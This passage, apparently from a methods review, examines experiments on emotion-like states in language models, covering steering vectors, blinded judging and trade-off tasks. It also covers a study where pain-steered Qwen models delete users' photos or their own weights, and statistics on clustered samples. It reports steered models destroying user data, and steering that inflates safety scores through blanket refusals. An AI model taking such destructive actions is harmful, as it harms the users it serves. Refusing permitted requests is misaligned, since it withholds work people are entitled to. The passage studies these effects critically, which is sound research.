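In the main test, the vector was off while the model wrote its report. Ferrara therefore ran another version that kept the vector on throughout, including during the question and the answer. At strength 0.6, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At 1.5, Llama named it in 37.8%. But in a control under the same steering, Llama also judged a neutral passage by someone else to express pain 38.3% of the time, so the vector was affecting its judgements about emotion in general.

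Fear and sadness gave different results. Ferrara tested 20 combinations of model, emotion and strength. In six of them, the model named the emotion more often in itself than in the neutral passage.

| Model | Added emotion | Strength | Named in itself | Named in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fear | 1.5 | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | Fear | 0.6 | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fear | 1.5 | 15.8% | 0% |
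| Llama-3.1-8B | Fear | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sadness | 1.5 | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sadness | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.8% |

In two other combinations, the model named sadness less often in itself than in the passage. With 20 comparisons, one or two small differences could be chance, but the 30-point difference for fear in Qwen2.5-7B is too large for that. It suggests that a model's reports of its own fear can carry some information. However, the difference appeared at a strength where most reports were no longer in a usable format, and a single model judge classified the emotion they expressed.

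A model's denial is therefore not good evidence that an emotion-like state is absent. Ferrara's models reported that nothing had changed even when a probe could identify the state almost perfectly. Positive reports count as evidence only if they are more frequent than the text alone would produce, and more frequent than the steered model's reports about someone else. Larger models may be better at reporting their states. Ferrara cites work by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in which production models sometimes detected and named concepts that researchers had added to their internal activity.

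The text-only control cannot be used when the state is induced by description, because the text is itself the induction. If the office agent reads that it will be shut down and reports fear, an experimenter cannot remove the state while keeping the words. The closest equivalent is to show another copy of the model the same messages, presented as addressed to someone else, and have it predict what the recipient would report.

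### Human and model judges

A judge has to score free-text replies, and the scores depend on what the judge knows. Suppose the office agent's replies are equally calm after both notices, but the judge can see which notice preceded each reply. A judge biased towards finding fear after a shutdown notice might label 15% of those replies fearful and only 5% of the others, and the ten-point difference would come entirely from the scoring.

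A blind judge is not told which condition a reply came from. For free-text reports, Ferrara used a judge from a different model family and showed it only the statement to be labelled. Blinding is harder when the reply mentions the shutdown. Researchers can remove such sentences or score the agent's work on an unrelated task. They can then test the blinding by asking the judge to guess the condition. If it guesses better than chance, the material still contains clues.

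*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without blinding. One part of the benchmark adapts classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to react to a neutral cue that has repeatedly come before something unpleasant. Experiments on learned fear often use this method. A study of learned fear could easily use the benchmark's readout, though Qin and colleagues don't claim that their models are afraid and leave emotional conditioning to future work.

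In a typical item, a tool fails whenever the user's request contains a certain phrase. After some unrelated conversation, the user makes a similar request. The model passes if its first response avoids the failing tool, warns the user, or asks for clarification. GPT-4o-mini judges the response. It reads the learning history, identifies the cue and the bad outcome, and decides whether the response shows learned avoidance, so its scoring isn't blind to what the model is supposed to have learned.

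In one of the benchmark's published examples, the model receives warnings whenever it creates a web address with the insecure "http" protocol, and none when it uses "https". The user then asks for a website address without specifying a protocol. An "https" address counts as learned avoidance, but most assistants would probably use "https" without having received any warnings. Testing a copy of the model that had not received them would show whether the warnings made a difference. The benchmark includes such a control for priming, another kind of memory it tests, but not for conditioning, the kind tested here.

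The judge sometimes withheld credit, finding that models avoided jargon after a user's negative reaction only about 4% of the time. Qin and colleagues also rescored all 17 models with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the top eleven and bottom two kept their ranks. GPT-4o-mini had helped to write the items and was one of the models under test, yet its score hardly changed under the other judge (50.9 and 51.0). This is good evidence against favouritism, but it does not show that either judge was right about learning, because knowing the history could mislead both in the same way.

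Two doctoral students scored five human participants, agreed on every answer, and gave all five full marks. The study reports no human check of the judge's verdicts on the models' conditioning answers, so this scoring does not resolve the doubt about those verdicts.

A useful check would have people score a sample of the models' replies from every condition, without knowing the conditions or the judge's labels. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading if one label is rare. Suppose the judge and a person each call 10% of replies fearful and agree on 92% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

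(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

The judge should also make errors at about the same rate in each condition. Equal error rates usually make a real effect look smaller, but a judge that errs more often after shutdown notices can create a spurious effect.

### Better readouts for the shutdown notice

Scoring the office agent's gamble requires no judge, because a program can record which option the agent picks. But the researchers have not shown that this measure is consistent. To test it, they could vary the order and names of the options and add several gambles with different amounts. They could also split the runs for each of the twenty paraphrases of a notice into two halves and check whether the paraphrases that produce more safe choices in one half also do so in the other. If they don't, correlating safe choices with other measures would be of little use.

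The researchers can copy the conversation just after the notice and take a different measurement in each copy, so that no measurement affects another. The model takes the gamble in one copy, labels ambiguous messages as routine or threatening in a second, and answers questions about its state in a third. With people, this would require three separate groups.

The third copy should rate both how tense and how calm it is, and researchers should count refusals separately. Other copies would read the same messages, presented as another assistant's, and predict that assistant's ratings. If the agent rated its tension at 3.2 out of 9 after its own shutdown notice, and the copies predicted 3.1 for the other assistant, the agent's rating would show almost nothing beyond what can be inferred from the text. A rating of 1 could mean that the agent has no fear-like state or that it has learned to deny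 one.

The message labels are a better main measure than the self-report because collecting them doesn't require asking the agent about its feelings, and a program can count them. If the researchers also want to score the agent's reasons for each label, they should remove all mention of the notice before a judge sees those reasons, and have people score a few hundred of the same replies under the same conditions.

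## Choice tasks and changes made inside the model

Choices can provide evidence about a model that has learned to deny having feelings. The office agent may answer every question about fear in the same way, but it still has to take either the gamble or the certain 5 points. If one option carries a penalty, researchers can increase the penalty until the model switches to the other option, which gives a rough measure of how strongly it favoured the first. Animal researchers have used similar tests to find out how hard hens will work for a resource and whether lame chickens will select a painkiller.

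Choices still need interpretation, because an agent that gives up points to avoid something may be trying to escape a state it is in, following a rule, or picking whichever option is presented first.

### Points against stated pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted the animal trade-off for language models. They told models to score as many points as possible in a simple game where some choices came with a stated pain penalty or pleasure reward. Some models, but not all, pursued points when the stated pain or pleasure was mild and switched to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once it was intense.

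Keeling and colleagues took this as evidence that some models have fine-grained representations of how motivating pain and pleasure are. They left open whether those representations motivate the models themselves, and concluded that language models were not yet candidates for sentience. They note that the argument from trade-offs in animals also depends on similarities to the human nervous system.

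The main objection is that the pain existed only as words in the prompt. Suppose a model values each option at

points − *w* × stated pain

where *w* is the weight it gives to pain. If the painful option pays 12 points and the painless one pays 5, a model with *w* = 1 switches when the stated pain exceeds 7. It would switch at the same place if the prompt threatened it with units of paperwork and it gave paperwork the same weight. Nothing happens to the model when it accepts the penalty. The graded switch therefore shows that the model can weigh a stated loss against a stated gain, as it could under any other rule.

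Researchers could replace pain with an emotionally neutral penalty on the same scale to test whether the word matters. But extrapolation from text would also explain a difference, because people write a lot about avoiding pain, and it is easy to guess that worse pain justifies a larger sacrifice. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) criticise such trade-off designs because they often lack matched controls without emotional content. Their own study uses steering to induce a candidate for a pain-like state, then offers the model a way out.

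### What an identical prompt rules out

When steered and unsteered copies of a model get the same prompt, differences in prompt length, topic or hints about the expected result cannot explain a difference in their choices. A forecaster given only the prompt would have to predict no difference between the copies.

The text used to build an emotion vector can still affect the result. Researchers usually build the vector from sentences about that emotion, so adding it may make the model continue as if it had just read them. Researchers can check this by putting those sentences in the context of an unsteered copy and seeing whether it makes the same choices. The vector may also evoke a character the model has learned from stories, such as a despairing or cruel person.

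Adding a large vector in any direction can damage the model's processing, so that it no longer weighs the options properly. A vector meant for one emotion also usually overlaps with vectors for similar emotions. This overlap matters because similar emotions can have opposite effects on behaviour, as "desperate" and "nervous" did in the earlier finding on blackmail in Claude.

### A direction for pain in 25 models

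To separate pain from other unpleasant things, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe physical, psychological, social, moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (lasting confusion or repeated failure) pain. The other five are controls that cover fear, negative emotion, bad states of the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. One version of the set used a fixed template in which only one or two key words changed, and another used natural language. Most of the later tests used the vector from the natural-language version.

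The researchers computed a pain direction in 25 open models from five families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their method was much like the one Sofroniew and colleagues had used to compute emotion vectors for Claude, except that the researchers used the control sentences to compute both the average they subtracted and the directions they removed.

On sentences not used to calculate the direction, a pain sentence scored higher than a control sentence with a probability of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. Static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers and involve no language model, reached 0.84 to 0.88, so vocabulary alone is enough to produce most of the separation. In a harder test, sentences about injuries that cause no pain scored below the pain sentences but above the other controls, so the direction also picks up some information about injury.

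How distinct pain seems from fear depends on which control sentences are subtracted to build the directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. With controls that included fear, the similarity was 0.12 between pain and fear and 0.21 between pain and negative emotion. But subtracting those controls removes much of what pain and fear have in common. When the researchers built every direction against neutral sentences only, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. A fear direction built against neutral text is therefore likely to contain a good deal of general unpleasantness.

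### The two-button task

For the choice experiments, Tagliabue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The larger ones mostly denied having feelings and would not engage with the task, so the researchers first trained all three to stop doing this. Each model then had to choose between two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "violet" and "yellow", across 101 short scenarios.

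In the original design, one button was described as relieving the model's pain but harming someone, for example by deleting a user's files. The other button flipped a switch connected to nothing. A working version of the relief button turned the steering off, while a fake version did nothing. Other copies of the model were steered with a random vector of the same length or not steered at all.

Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model never pressed the button that promised relief but deleted photographs of the user's children. It pressed the button 15.3% of the time when steered with random vectors and 54.7% of the time when steered with the pain direction. The first version of the study presented the button as a way to escape pain, but controls added in later versions contradict this reading.

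The model pressed a button more often, 75% of the time, when the researchers removed the promise of pain relief and described the button only as deleting the user's poems and photographs. If the model had been trying to escape pain, removing the promise should have made the button less attractive. The steered model also chose a button that relieved pain with no downside over the inert switch only 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering, although this should have been the easiest choice.

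The comparison between the working and fake buttons doesn't support the escape explanation, because repeat presses depended mostly on whether steering of any kind was still on. After pressing a harmful button, the steered model was 58 percentage points more likely to press it again if it had not worked, much as an animal might go back for more of a painkiller that has failed. Under random vectors, the gap was nearly as large, at 52 points.

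Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect passive coping, as in learned helplessness. They also consider that the direction may differ from pain in important ways, or that steering may overload the model's decisions. Passive coping is possible, but the task was modelled on animals that take painkillers for relief. If seeking relief would have counted as evidence of pain, and not seeking it counts as evidence of passive pain, neither result could be evidence against pain. The passive coping explanation would therefore have to be tested in a new experiment, with a new prediction.

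Other attempts to find relief-seeking also failed. The researchers gave an OLMo model a tool that would reset its internal state, without saying what the tool did. The model used it on 2% to 5% of turns when steered along the pain direction and on 7% to 9% when steered along a random one. In separate runs, the model used a tool to remove a general negative-valence direction on 21% to 35% of turns, so a model can use such a tool in some circumstances. These failures are weak evidence that relief-seeking is absent. In the designs with an undescribed button, for example, pressing it left the steered activity on earlier words in the context unchanged, so the model may not have detected any relief.

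### Controls for the harmful choices

The harmful choices themselves are harder to dismiss. Ferrara, who used the same pain direction in self-report experiments, repeated several of the comparisons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained not to deny feelings, took the harmful option in each study.

| Harmful option and alternative | Study | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
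|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or flip an inert switch | Tagliabue and colleagues | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| | Ferrara | 0% | 9% | 5% | 62% | 73% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a desk lamp | Tagliabue and colleagues | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| | Ferrara | 0% | 8% | 4% | 16% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a desk lamp | Tagliabue and colleagues | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
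| | Ferrara | 5% | 26% | 15% | 42% | 89% |

Ferrara's results agree closely with the original paper's, but he used that paper's vectors for this model. His results therefore confirm what those vectors do, but cannot show that they represent pain. Without the training against denial, the model still chose to delete the photographs rather than turn on the lamp more often under pain (80% of the time) than under sadness (29%), so the training did not create the effect. The contrast was weaker in the smallest Qwen model, at 44% under pain, 28% under a random vector and 20% under sadness.

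The alternative offered affects how specific to pain the result appears. Sadness produced almost as many harmful choices as pain when the alternative was an inert switch, but far fewer when it was a lamp. Researchers who used only the inert switch could have concluded that any low mood makes models destructive, and researchers who left out sadness would have attributed the whole effect to pain.

The order of the buttons also affects the model's choice. In Ferrara's repeat of the test with the original relief buttons, without the training against denial, the pain-steered model deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when the relief button came first and in 15.8% when it came second. In the remaining 84.2% of the latter trials, it chose the other button, which now came first, so it usually chose the first button regardless of what that button did.

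Across both orders, the model deleted the photographs in 54% of trials. A model that ignored the descriptions and always chose the same position would have deleted them in 50%. A rise from 0% to about 50% can therefore look like a strong attraction to harm when the model has only stopped using the descriptions. The 55% that Tagliabue and colleagues reported for this pair may have the same explanation, since they also found order effects at that steering strength.

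The order of the options was balanced, so choosing by position alone would give 50%. Position therefore cannot explain the 83% and 88% in the comparisons with a lamp, and the description must have influenced those choices. A general preference for deletion doesn't explain them either, because when Tagliabue and colleagues had the steered model choose between deleting the user's photographs and deleting the user's spam folder, it deleted the photographs 94% of the time.

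Damage to the model's knowledge is also unlikely to explain the 32-billion-parameter model's result. It answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly under the pain direction, 137 without steering and 138 under a random direction. It also answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly. But steering lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those two-option questions from 100% to 76.5%, and the steered model chose to delete the photographs instead of flipping an inert switch 51% of the time. Difficulty in choosing between any two options could explain much of that model's result.

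A single random vector provides little assurance, because random vectors differ in their effects. Tagliabue and colleagues later tried 100 of them. In four comparisons without a promise of relief, no more than five random vectors produced as many harmful choices as the pain direction. If *k* of *N* random vectors do at least as well as the one under test, a simple estimate of how often chance would produce such a result is

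(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

This gives a p-value of at most 6/101, or about 0.06, for each comparison without relief. Across the five buttons that promised relief and did harm, 22 of the 100 random vectors matched or beat the pain direction, so the p-value is 23/101, or about 0.23. With only ten random vectors, the p-value could not fall below 1/11, however strong the effect.

### Does the steered model prefer harm?

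Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether these choices express a preference by asking the model which button was better to press and which was worse. Without steering, the model always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. When steered with the pain direction, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. The researchers therefore do not interpret the choices as an explicit preference for harm. The vector may make the model choose the most destructive description whatever the question is.

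Another possible explanation is that steering makes the model act as a character learned from text. Under steering, models write that they are worthless, a failure or a bad person, and a character who believes this might well delete both someone's photographs and itself. The steered model sent a false answer in only 1 of 404 trials, and it agreed with users' false claims less often than when steered along random directions. This is evidence against a generally malicious character, which would probably also lie, but a self-destructive character could still produce the pattern.

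The effect also appears only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices hardly changed. At one and a half times the usual strength, the share of trials in which the model deleted the photographs instead of flipping the inert switch fell from 95% to 40% when that button came first, and rose to 71% when it came second.

It is unclear whether activity along the pain direction ever reaches the effective range without steering. In 140 replayed conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, the direction was active, but in 560 opportunities the model never chose the button that only did harm. Steering may therefore show what the direction does at an artificial strength rather than in normal use.

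Removing the pain direction had little effect either. In 24 of the 25 models, replies to hostile conversations stayed essentially the same. This test could not detect much, because even before the removal the models mostly agreed with the user or recited that they had no feelings.

### Whose harm the direction tracks

If the direction is part of a pain-like state, it should be more active when harm concerns the model than when it concerns someone else. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 420 short conversations. They measured the direction's activity just before the model's reply, in standard deviations from the average across all conversations. Harm directed at the model scored 0.43, users' suffering −0.60 and neutral conversations −0.35. Harm directed at the model scored higher than users' suffering in all 25 models.

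The two groups of conversations differed in the type of harm as well as the victim: the model received insults, rejection and threats, while the users described grief, abuse and illness. When the researchers rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the scores fell by 0.39 to 0.51, which suggests that the target matters. But the scores also differed between harm to the next speaker and the other speaker's suffering when the model was about to write the user's next line, and when it played a nurse or a talking teapot. The direction may follow whoever speaks next, so the state may not be the model's own.

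Ferrara presented the same twenty insults and threats in three framings, as something said to the assistant, something about to be said to a coworker, and something a partner had said to the user. He subtracted the scores of neutral requests in the same framings. At the late layer where he had built the direction, harm to the assistant raised the score in all three models he tested, but harm to the coworker or the user raised it more.

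Tagliabue told Ferrara that the original comparison had used middle layers. Ferrara then rebuilt the direction separately at every layer and found that the ordering changed with depth. Harm to the assistant scored reliably higher than harm to both other people in 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in early and middle layers. At the layers chosen for the original comparison, harm to the assistant scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B and tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models. In most later layers, harm to other people scored higher.

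First-person pain sentences scored about twice as far above their controls as third-person ones did, which does not support the simplest objection, that the direction only signals that a text is about pain. But researchers who can choose among dozens of layers can find support for either answer about whose harm the direction tracks. They need to choose the layer in advance and justify it, or report results for every layer, as Ferrara did.

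### A stored fear that a program looks up

Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, used steering to imitate fear conditioning in Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. Glover gave the model three threatening experiences in a derelict warehouse district and three pleasant ones in a sunny market. For each experience, a program stored a summary of the model's early-layer activity, which it used to recognise similar places, and an emotion vector from a later layer. When a new scene resembled a stored one, the program added the matching emotion vector while the model continued the story.

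The new scenes ranged from a derelict industrial area to a return to the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how threatening each continuation was, from 1 to 10, without being told which condition had produced it. An animal that has learned to fear a place should respond more strongly to places that resemble it more closely. The experiment therefore measured the slope of the threat ratings against the scenes' similarity to the warehouse district.

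| Condition | Slope of threat ratings |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.56 |
| Stored emotion vector | 0.80 |
| Text describing the past events | 1.20 |
| Text and vector | 1.13 |

Much of this gradient came from the scenes themselves, not from memory. The scenes closest to the warehouse district were darker, and the model wrote more threatening stories about them even without a stored vector. This effect accounted for 70% of the slope in the vector condition. The vector added 0.24 to the slope, and plain text about the past events added 0.64.

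Glover's retrieval rule also sets the direction of the added slope in advance, because the program selects a threatening memory for scenes like the warehouse and a pleasant one for scenes like the market. The vector lowered the average threat rating in the market from 2.45 to 1.80 and raised it from 3.45 to 4.88 on a dark residential street, which moderately resembled the warehouse. If frightening vectors make stories more frightening and pleasant ones make them less so, this rule will steepen the slope whether or not the model has learned to fear anything.

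None of the four conditions used a random vector or assigned the stored vectors to scenes at random. Random assignment should return the slope to about 0.56, and adding the same fearful vector to every scene should raise all the ratings without steepening the slope much. Both results would confirm that the lookup program supplies the extra gradation. The association between scenes and vectors is stored in software outside the model, whereas an animal learns such associations itself.

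In a second task, the model chose between a blue path with a bad history and a red path with a good one. It took the red path 20% of the time with no memory, 22% with the vector, 52% with the text and 80% with both. Glover concludes that emotion turns knowledge into action, as the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed for people. The vector is unlikely to have simply removed the model's preference for blue, because on its own it raised the rate by only two percentage points.

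Glover chose the steering strength after a sweep in which the share of good choices rose from 15% to 67%. At the chosen strength, about half of the responses drifted into unrelated stories, and the percentages count only valid responses. A new run would be much more convincing if it fixed the strength in advance, included random vectors for comparison and counted every response.

### When a model scores better by not answering

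Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along three dimensions: valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They found the relevant parts of the model's activity by giving it the same task with different emotional labels and recording what changed. They then tested reasoning, writing, safety and agent performance.

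The model seemed much safer at high dominance, but it also gave generic "I cannot answer" replies, and the share of valid answers fell significantly. At a setting of +6, the probability of a safety risk was on average 68.3% better than in the neutral state, which Sun and colleagues attribute to more controlled and disciplined behaviour.

A steered model can give fewer harmful answers simply because it refuses more requests. Suppose an unsteered model answers all of 100 dangerous requests, and 20 of its answers are harmful. A steered model refuses 60 of them and answers 40, of which 8 are harmful. The risk per request has fallen from 20% to 8%, a drop of 60%, but 20% of the answers are still harmful. Refusing dangerous requests is often right, so the improvement may be useful, but it would be evidence of better judgement only if the model still answered harmless requests normally.

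On reasoning tasks, performance was best at moderate settings and worse at the extremes. This inverted U resembles a well-known finding about arousal in people, but it could also occur if strong steering in either direction damages the model. When Sun and colleagues replaced the selected components with random ones in one logic task, performance varied 70.9% less across settings. This is evidence that the selected components had some effect in that task. They report no such control for the safety or agent experiments, where some of their largest effects appeared.

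Picking the best steering setting after seeing the results also exaggerates gains. Even if steering had no effect, one of several positive and negative settings would usually beat the neutral one by chance.

### Steering the office agent

In a steering version of the shutdown-notice experiment, every copy of the office agent would read the harmless printer notice, and some copies would also receive a fear vector.

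The original gamble is a poor test of fearful caution, because a vector that merely confused the agent would also push the share of safe choices from 40% towards 50%. The researchers could reduce the prize until unsteered copies take the safe option 60% of the time. Confusion would then lower the share towards 50%, while fearful caution should raise it. They would also balance the order of the options and report the results for each order separately.

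At a minimum, they would need the following controls:

- **A dose series.** The researchers test several strengths, including the level the fear vector reaches naturally after a shutdown notice. They pick the main strength on separate runs, before looking at the choices that will test the hypothesis.
- **Matched random vectors.** The researchers scale these to disrupt the agent's choice of words as much as the fear vector does, as in Ferrara's self-report tests. With 99 of them, the lowest possible chance estimate is 1/100.
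- **Neighbouring emotions.** Sadness, anger, desperation and nervousness vectors, built from the same kinds of sentences against the same baseline, show whether the effect belongs to fear.
- **Unrelated abilities.** Factual questions and simple two-option questions, asked in both orders under the same steering, show whether the agent can still use the options it reads.
- **Invalid answers.** The researchers report refusals, unusable replies and changes of subject for every condition and strength, and keep them in the total.

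In the conversations that Tagliabue and colleagues tested, shutdown threats scored 0.70 on the fear direction and only 0.23 on the pain direction. But steering with fear rarely made the model choose harm, so destructive choices would be a poor measure of a fear-like state. Cautious choices, or how the model labels ambiguous messages, would be better measures.

Even a clean result would show only that an added fear vector can change the agent's choices. To test whether the shutdown notice works through the same activity, the researchers would use the original pair of notices and remove the fear direction in some copies. If this shrank the ten-point difference between the notices, and removing random directions did not, the fear direction would be part of how the notice affects the agent. If the difference stayed the same, the notice might affect choices in another way, such as through a calculation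 about points, or the same information might be available elsewhere in the model's activity.

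## How many independent observations there are

The earlier calculations for the office agent treated every completion as an independent observation. With 1,000 completions after each notice, the ten-point rise in safe choices had a standard error of about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 points. This interval is about right for a claim about one pair of notices, but far too narrow for a claim about shutdown notices in general.

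When 1,000 people read a notice, each has a different history, but 1,000 completions from one model all come from the same weights. Lin accepts that completions of one prompt, each in a fresh context, may be independent draws from the model's possible answers. But they are like 1,000 tosses of a single coin, which can be used to estimate that coin's bias precisely but not how much coins differ.

### What counts as one observation

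Ecologists made a similar mistake for decades. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a hypothetical researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different rates one metre and ten metres down in a lake. The researcher fills sixteen bags with leaves and puts eight of them at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference would be evidence only that the two spots differ, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

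Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for presenting such a result as an effect of depth. He found the error in 27% of the 176 experimental studies he examined, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. In his view, the bags are measuring instruments, and the experimental units are the places where the researcher puts them. In an experiment on a language model, completions correspond to the bags and prompts to the places in the lake.

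The right unit therefore depends on the claim. Suppose the researchers collect 1,000 completions after each of the two original notices:

| Claim | What has to vary | How many they have |
|---|---|---|
| These two notices, as written, change this model's choices | Completions in fresh contexts | 1,000 per notice |
| Notices of this kind change this model's choices | Notices and the offices they appear in | 1 pair |
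| Threats to this model make it more cautious | Kinds of threat and kinds of task | 1 of each |
| Threats make language models more cautious | Models | 1 |

Several answers in one conversation count as a single observation because of carry-over. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that averaging 20 runs of each model to compare models leaves one observation per model.

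A few independent observations can be enough if the effect is large. In the anxiety study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 20 questions after each of five trauma stories, which gives five observations for a claim about trauma stories. Every story raised the anxiety score by at least 30 points on a scale from 20 to 80, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

Schank's *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* argues that Hurlbert's diagnosis rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. With 1,000 completions per notice, researchers can validly test whether two particular notices have different effects. But they can't use that test's *p*-value to support a claim about shutdown notices in general, because the test contains no information about how much one shutdown notice differs from another.

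### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists who study language have faced this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised how they treated the words and sentences in their experiments. Researchers would, for example, show the same nouns and verbs to many people, find that people responded faster to the verbs, and conclude that people respond faster to verbs in general. Their statistics allowed for differences between people but treated the chosen words as fixed, as if no others existed. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises the argument that words have idiosyncrasies, as participants do, and that the analysis has to account for both.

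Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests that accounted for only one of the two kinds of variation could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Clark's point matters even more for language models because an experiment on one model has a single subject, which leaves only the stimuli to sample. An experiment on people still has a sample of people even if it neglects its stimuli.

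### The design effect

To make a claim about shutdown notices in general, the researchers need many scenarios, each with its own office, notice, other messages and gamble. Suppose they write 20 scenarios with a printer notice and another 20 with a shutdown notice, and collect 50 completions for each scenario. They again have 1,000 completions per condition, with 40% safe choices in one and 50% in the other.

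Completions from the same scenario tend to agree, because some scenarios favour the safe option more than others. The intraclass correlation, *r*, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if the agent chooses the safe option equally often in every scenario, and 1 if it always gives the same answer within a scenario. If we assume an *r* of 0.3, the rate of safe choices varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. The agent could easily choose the safe option 20% of the time in one scenario and 70% in another.

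With *m* completions per scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent completions by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The survey statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values, cites it for language-model evaluations. Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

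1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 15.7 ≈ 64

Each condition therefore provides about as much information as 64 independent completions. The standard error of the difference rises from 2.2 points to √(0.4 × 0.6/64 + 0.5 × 0.5/64), or about 8.8 points, and the 95% interval widens from about ±4 points to about ±17. The shutdown notices might raise the rate of safe choices by as much as 27 points or lower it by as much as 7.

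Treating the completions as independent would also produce many false positives. If the two kinds of notice had the same average effect, a test using a standard error of 2.2 points when the true one was 8.8 would give a significant difference about 62% of the time instead of 5%.

Collecting more completions from the same scenarios hardly helps:

| Scenarios per condition | Completions per scenario | Total completions | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
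|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | ±17 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 | ±17 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±4 points |

With 20 scenarios and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, collecting ten times as many completions raises the effective sample size by less than three, and it can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Spreading the original 1,000 completions over 100 scenarios raises it to 270, though somebody has to write the additional scenarios.

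Clustering matters just as much in ordinary tests of ability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined results for Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. A similar adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages.

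Translations of one problem, like paraphrases of one notice, are versions of a single item. Twenty paraphrases can show that the result does not depend on an odd phrase, but they are not twenty independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore treats a prompt, all its paraphrases and every reply to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each reply separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

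All of this assumes that the scenarios are roughly a random sample of the situations the researchers want to describe, but researchers write the scenarios themselves or ask a model to do it. If one model writes all 20 from the same instructions, they may be so similar that even ±17 points is too narrow. Researchers can reduce this problem by having several people write scenarios independently and by limiting their conclusion to the kinds of office they included.

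### Why temperature zero does not help

Lowering the temperature reduces the random variation between completions, but Miller advises against doing so just to make results more precise. In his example, a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its probability of answering "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A temperature of zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the office experiment, a temperature of zero would raise the intraclass correlation to 1, so 50 completions of a scenario would provide no more information than one.

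If the agent answers with a single word and the developer reveals the model's probabilities, the researchers can record the probability of the safe option directly. This gives them the same result as sampling infinitely many completions, without changing the temperature. This method doesn't work if the agent reasons in writing before it chooses, because the probability then depends on what it has just written.

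Repeated completions are still useful, though most of the benefit comes from the first few. In Miller's example, which compares two models on 198 questions, sampling each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Using the same scenarios in both conditions

The easiest improvement is to use every scenario twice, once with each notice. Each notice can be given to a copy of the model in a fresh context, whereas a person who has seen one notice may respond differently to the second.

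Suppose the researchers run all 20 scenarios in both conditions and subtract the printer rate from the shutdown rate in each. The 20 differences average 10 points and have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is now 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. For 20 observations, the 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors either way:

10 ± 2.09 × 4.47 = 0.6 to 19.4 points

The interval has shrunk from ±17 to about ±9 because both rates are higher in an office where the agent is unusually cautious, and subtracting one rate from the other removes that shared increase. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty when two models answer the same questions. The reduction grows with the correlation between the two rates. Shrinking the interval to ±9 would require a correlation of about 0.74, and pairing would not narrow it at all if the correlation were zero.

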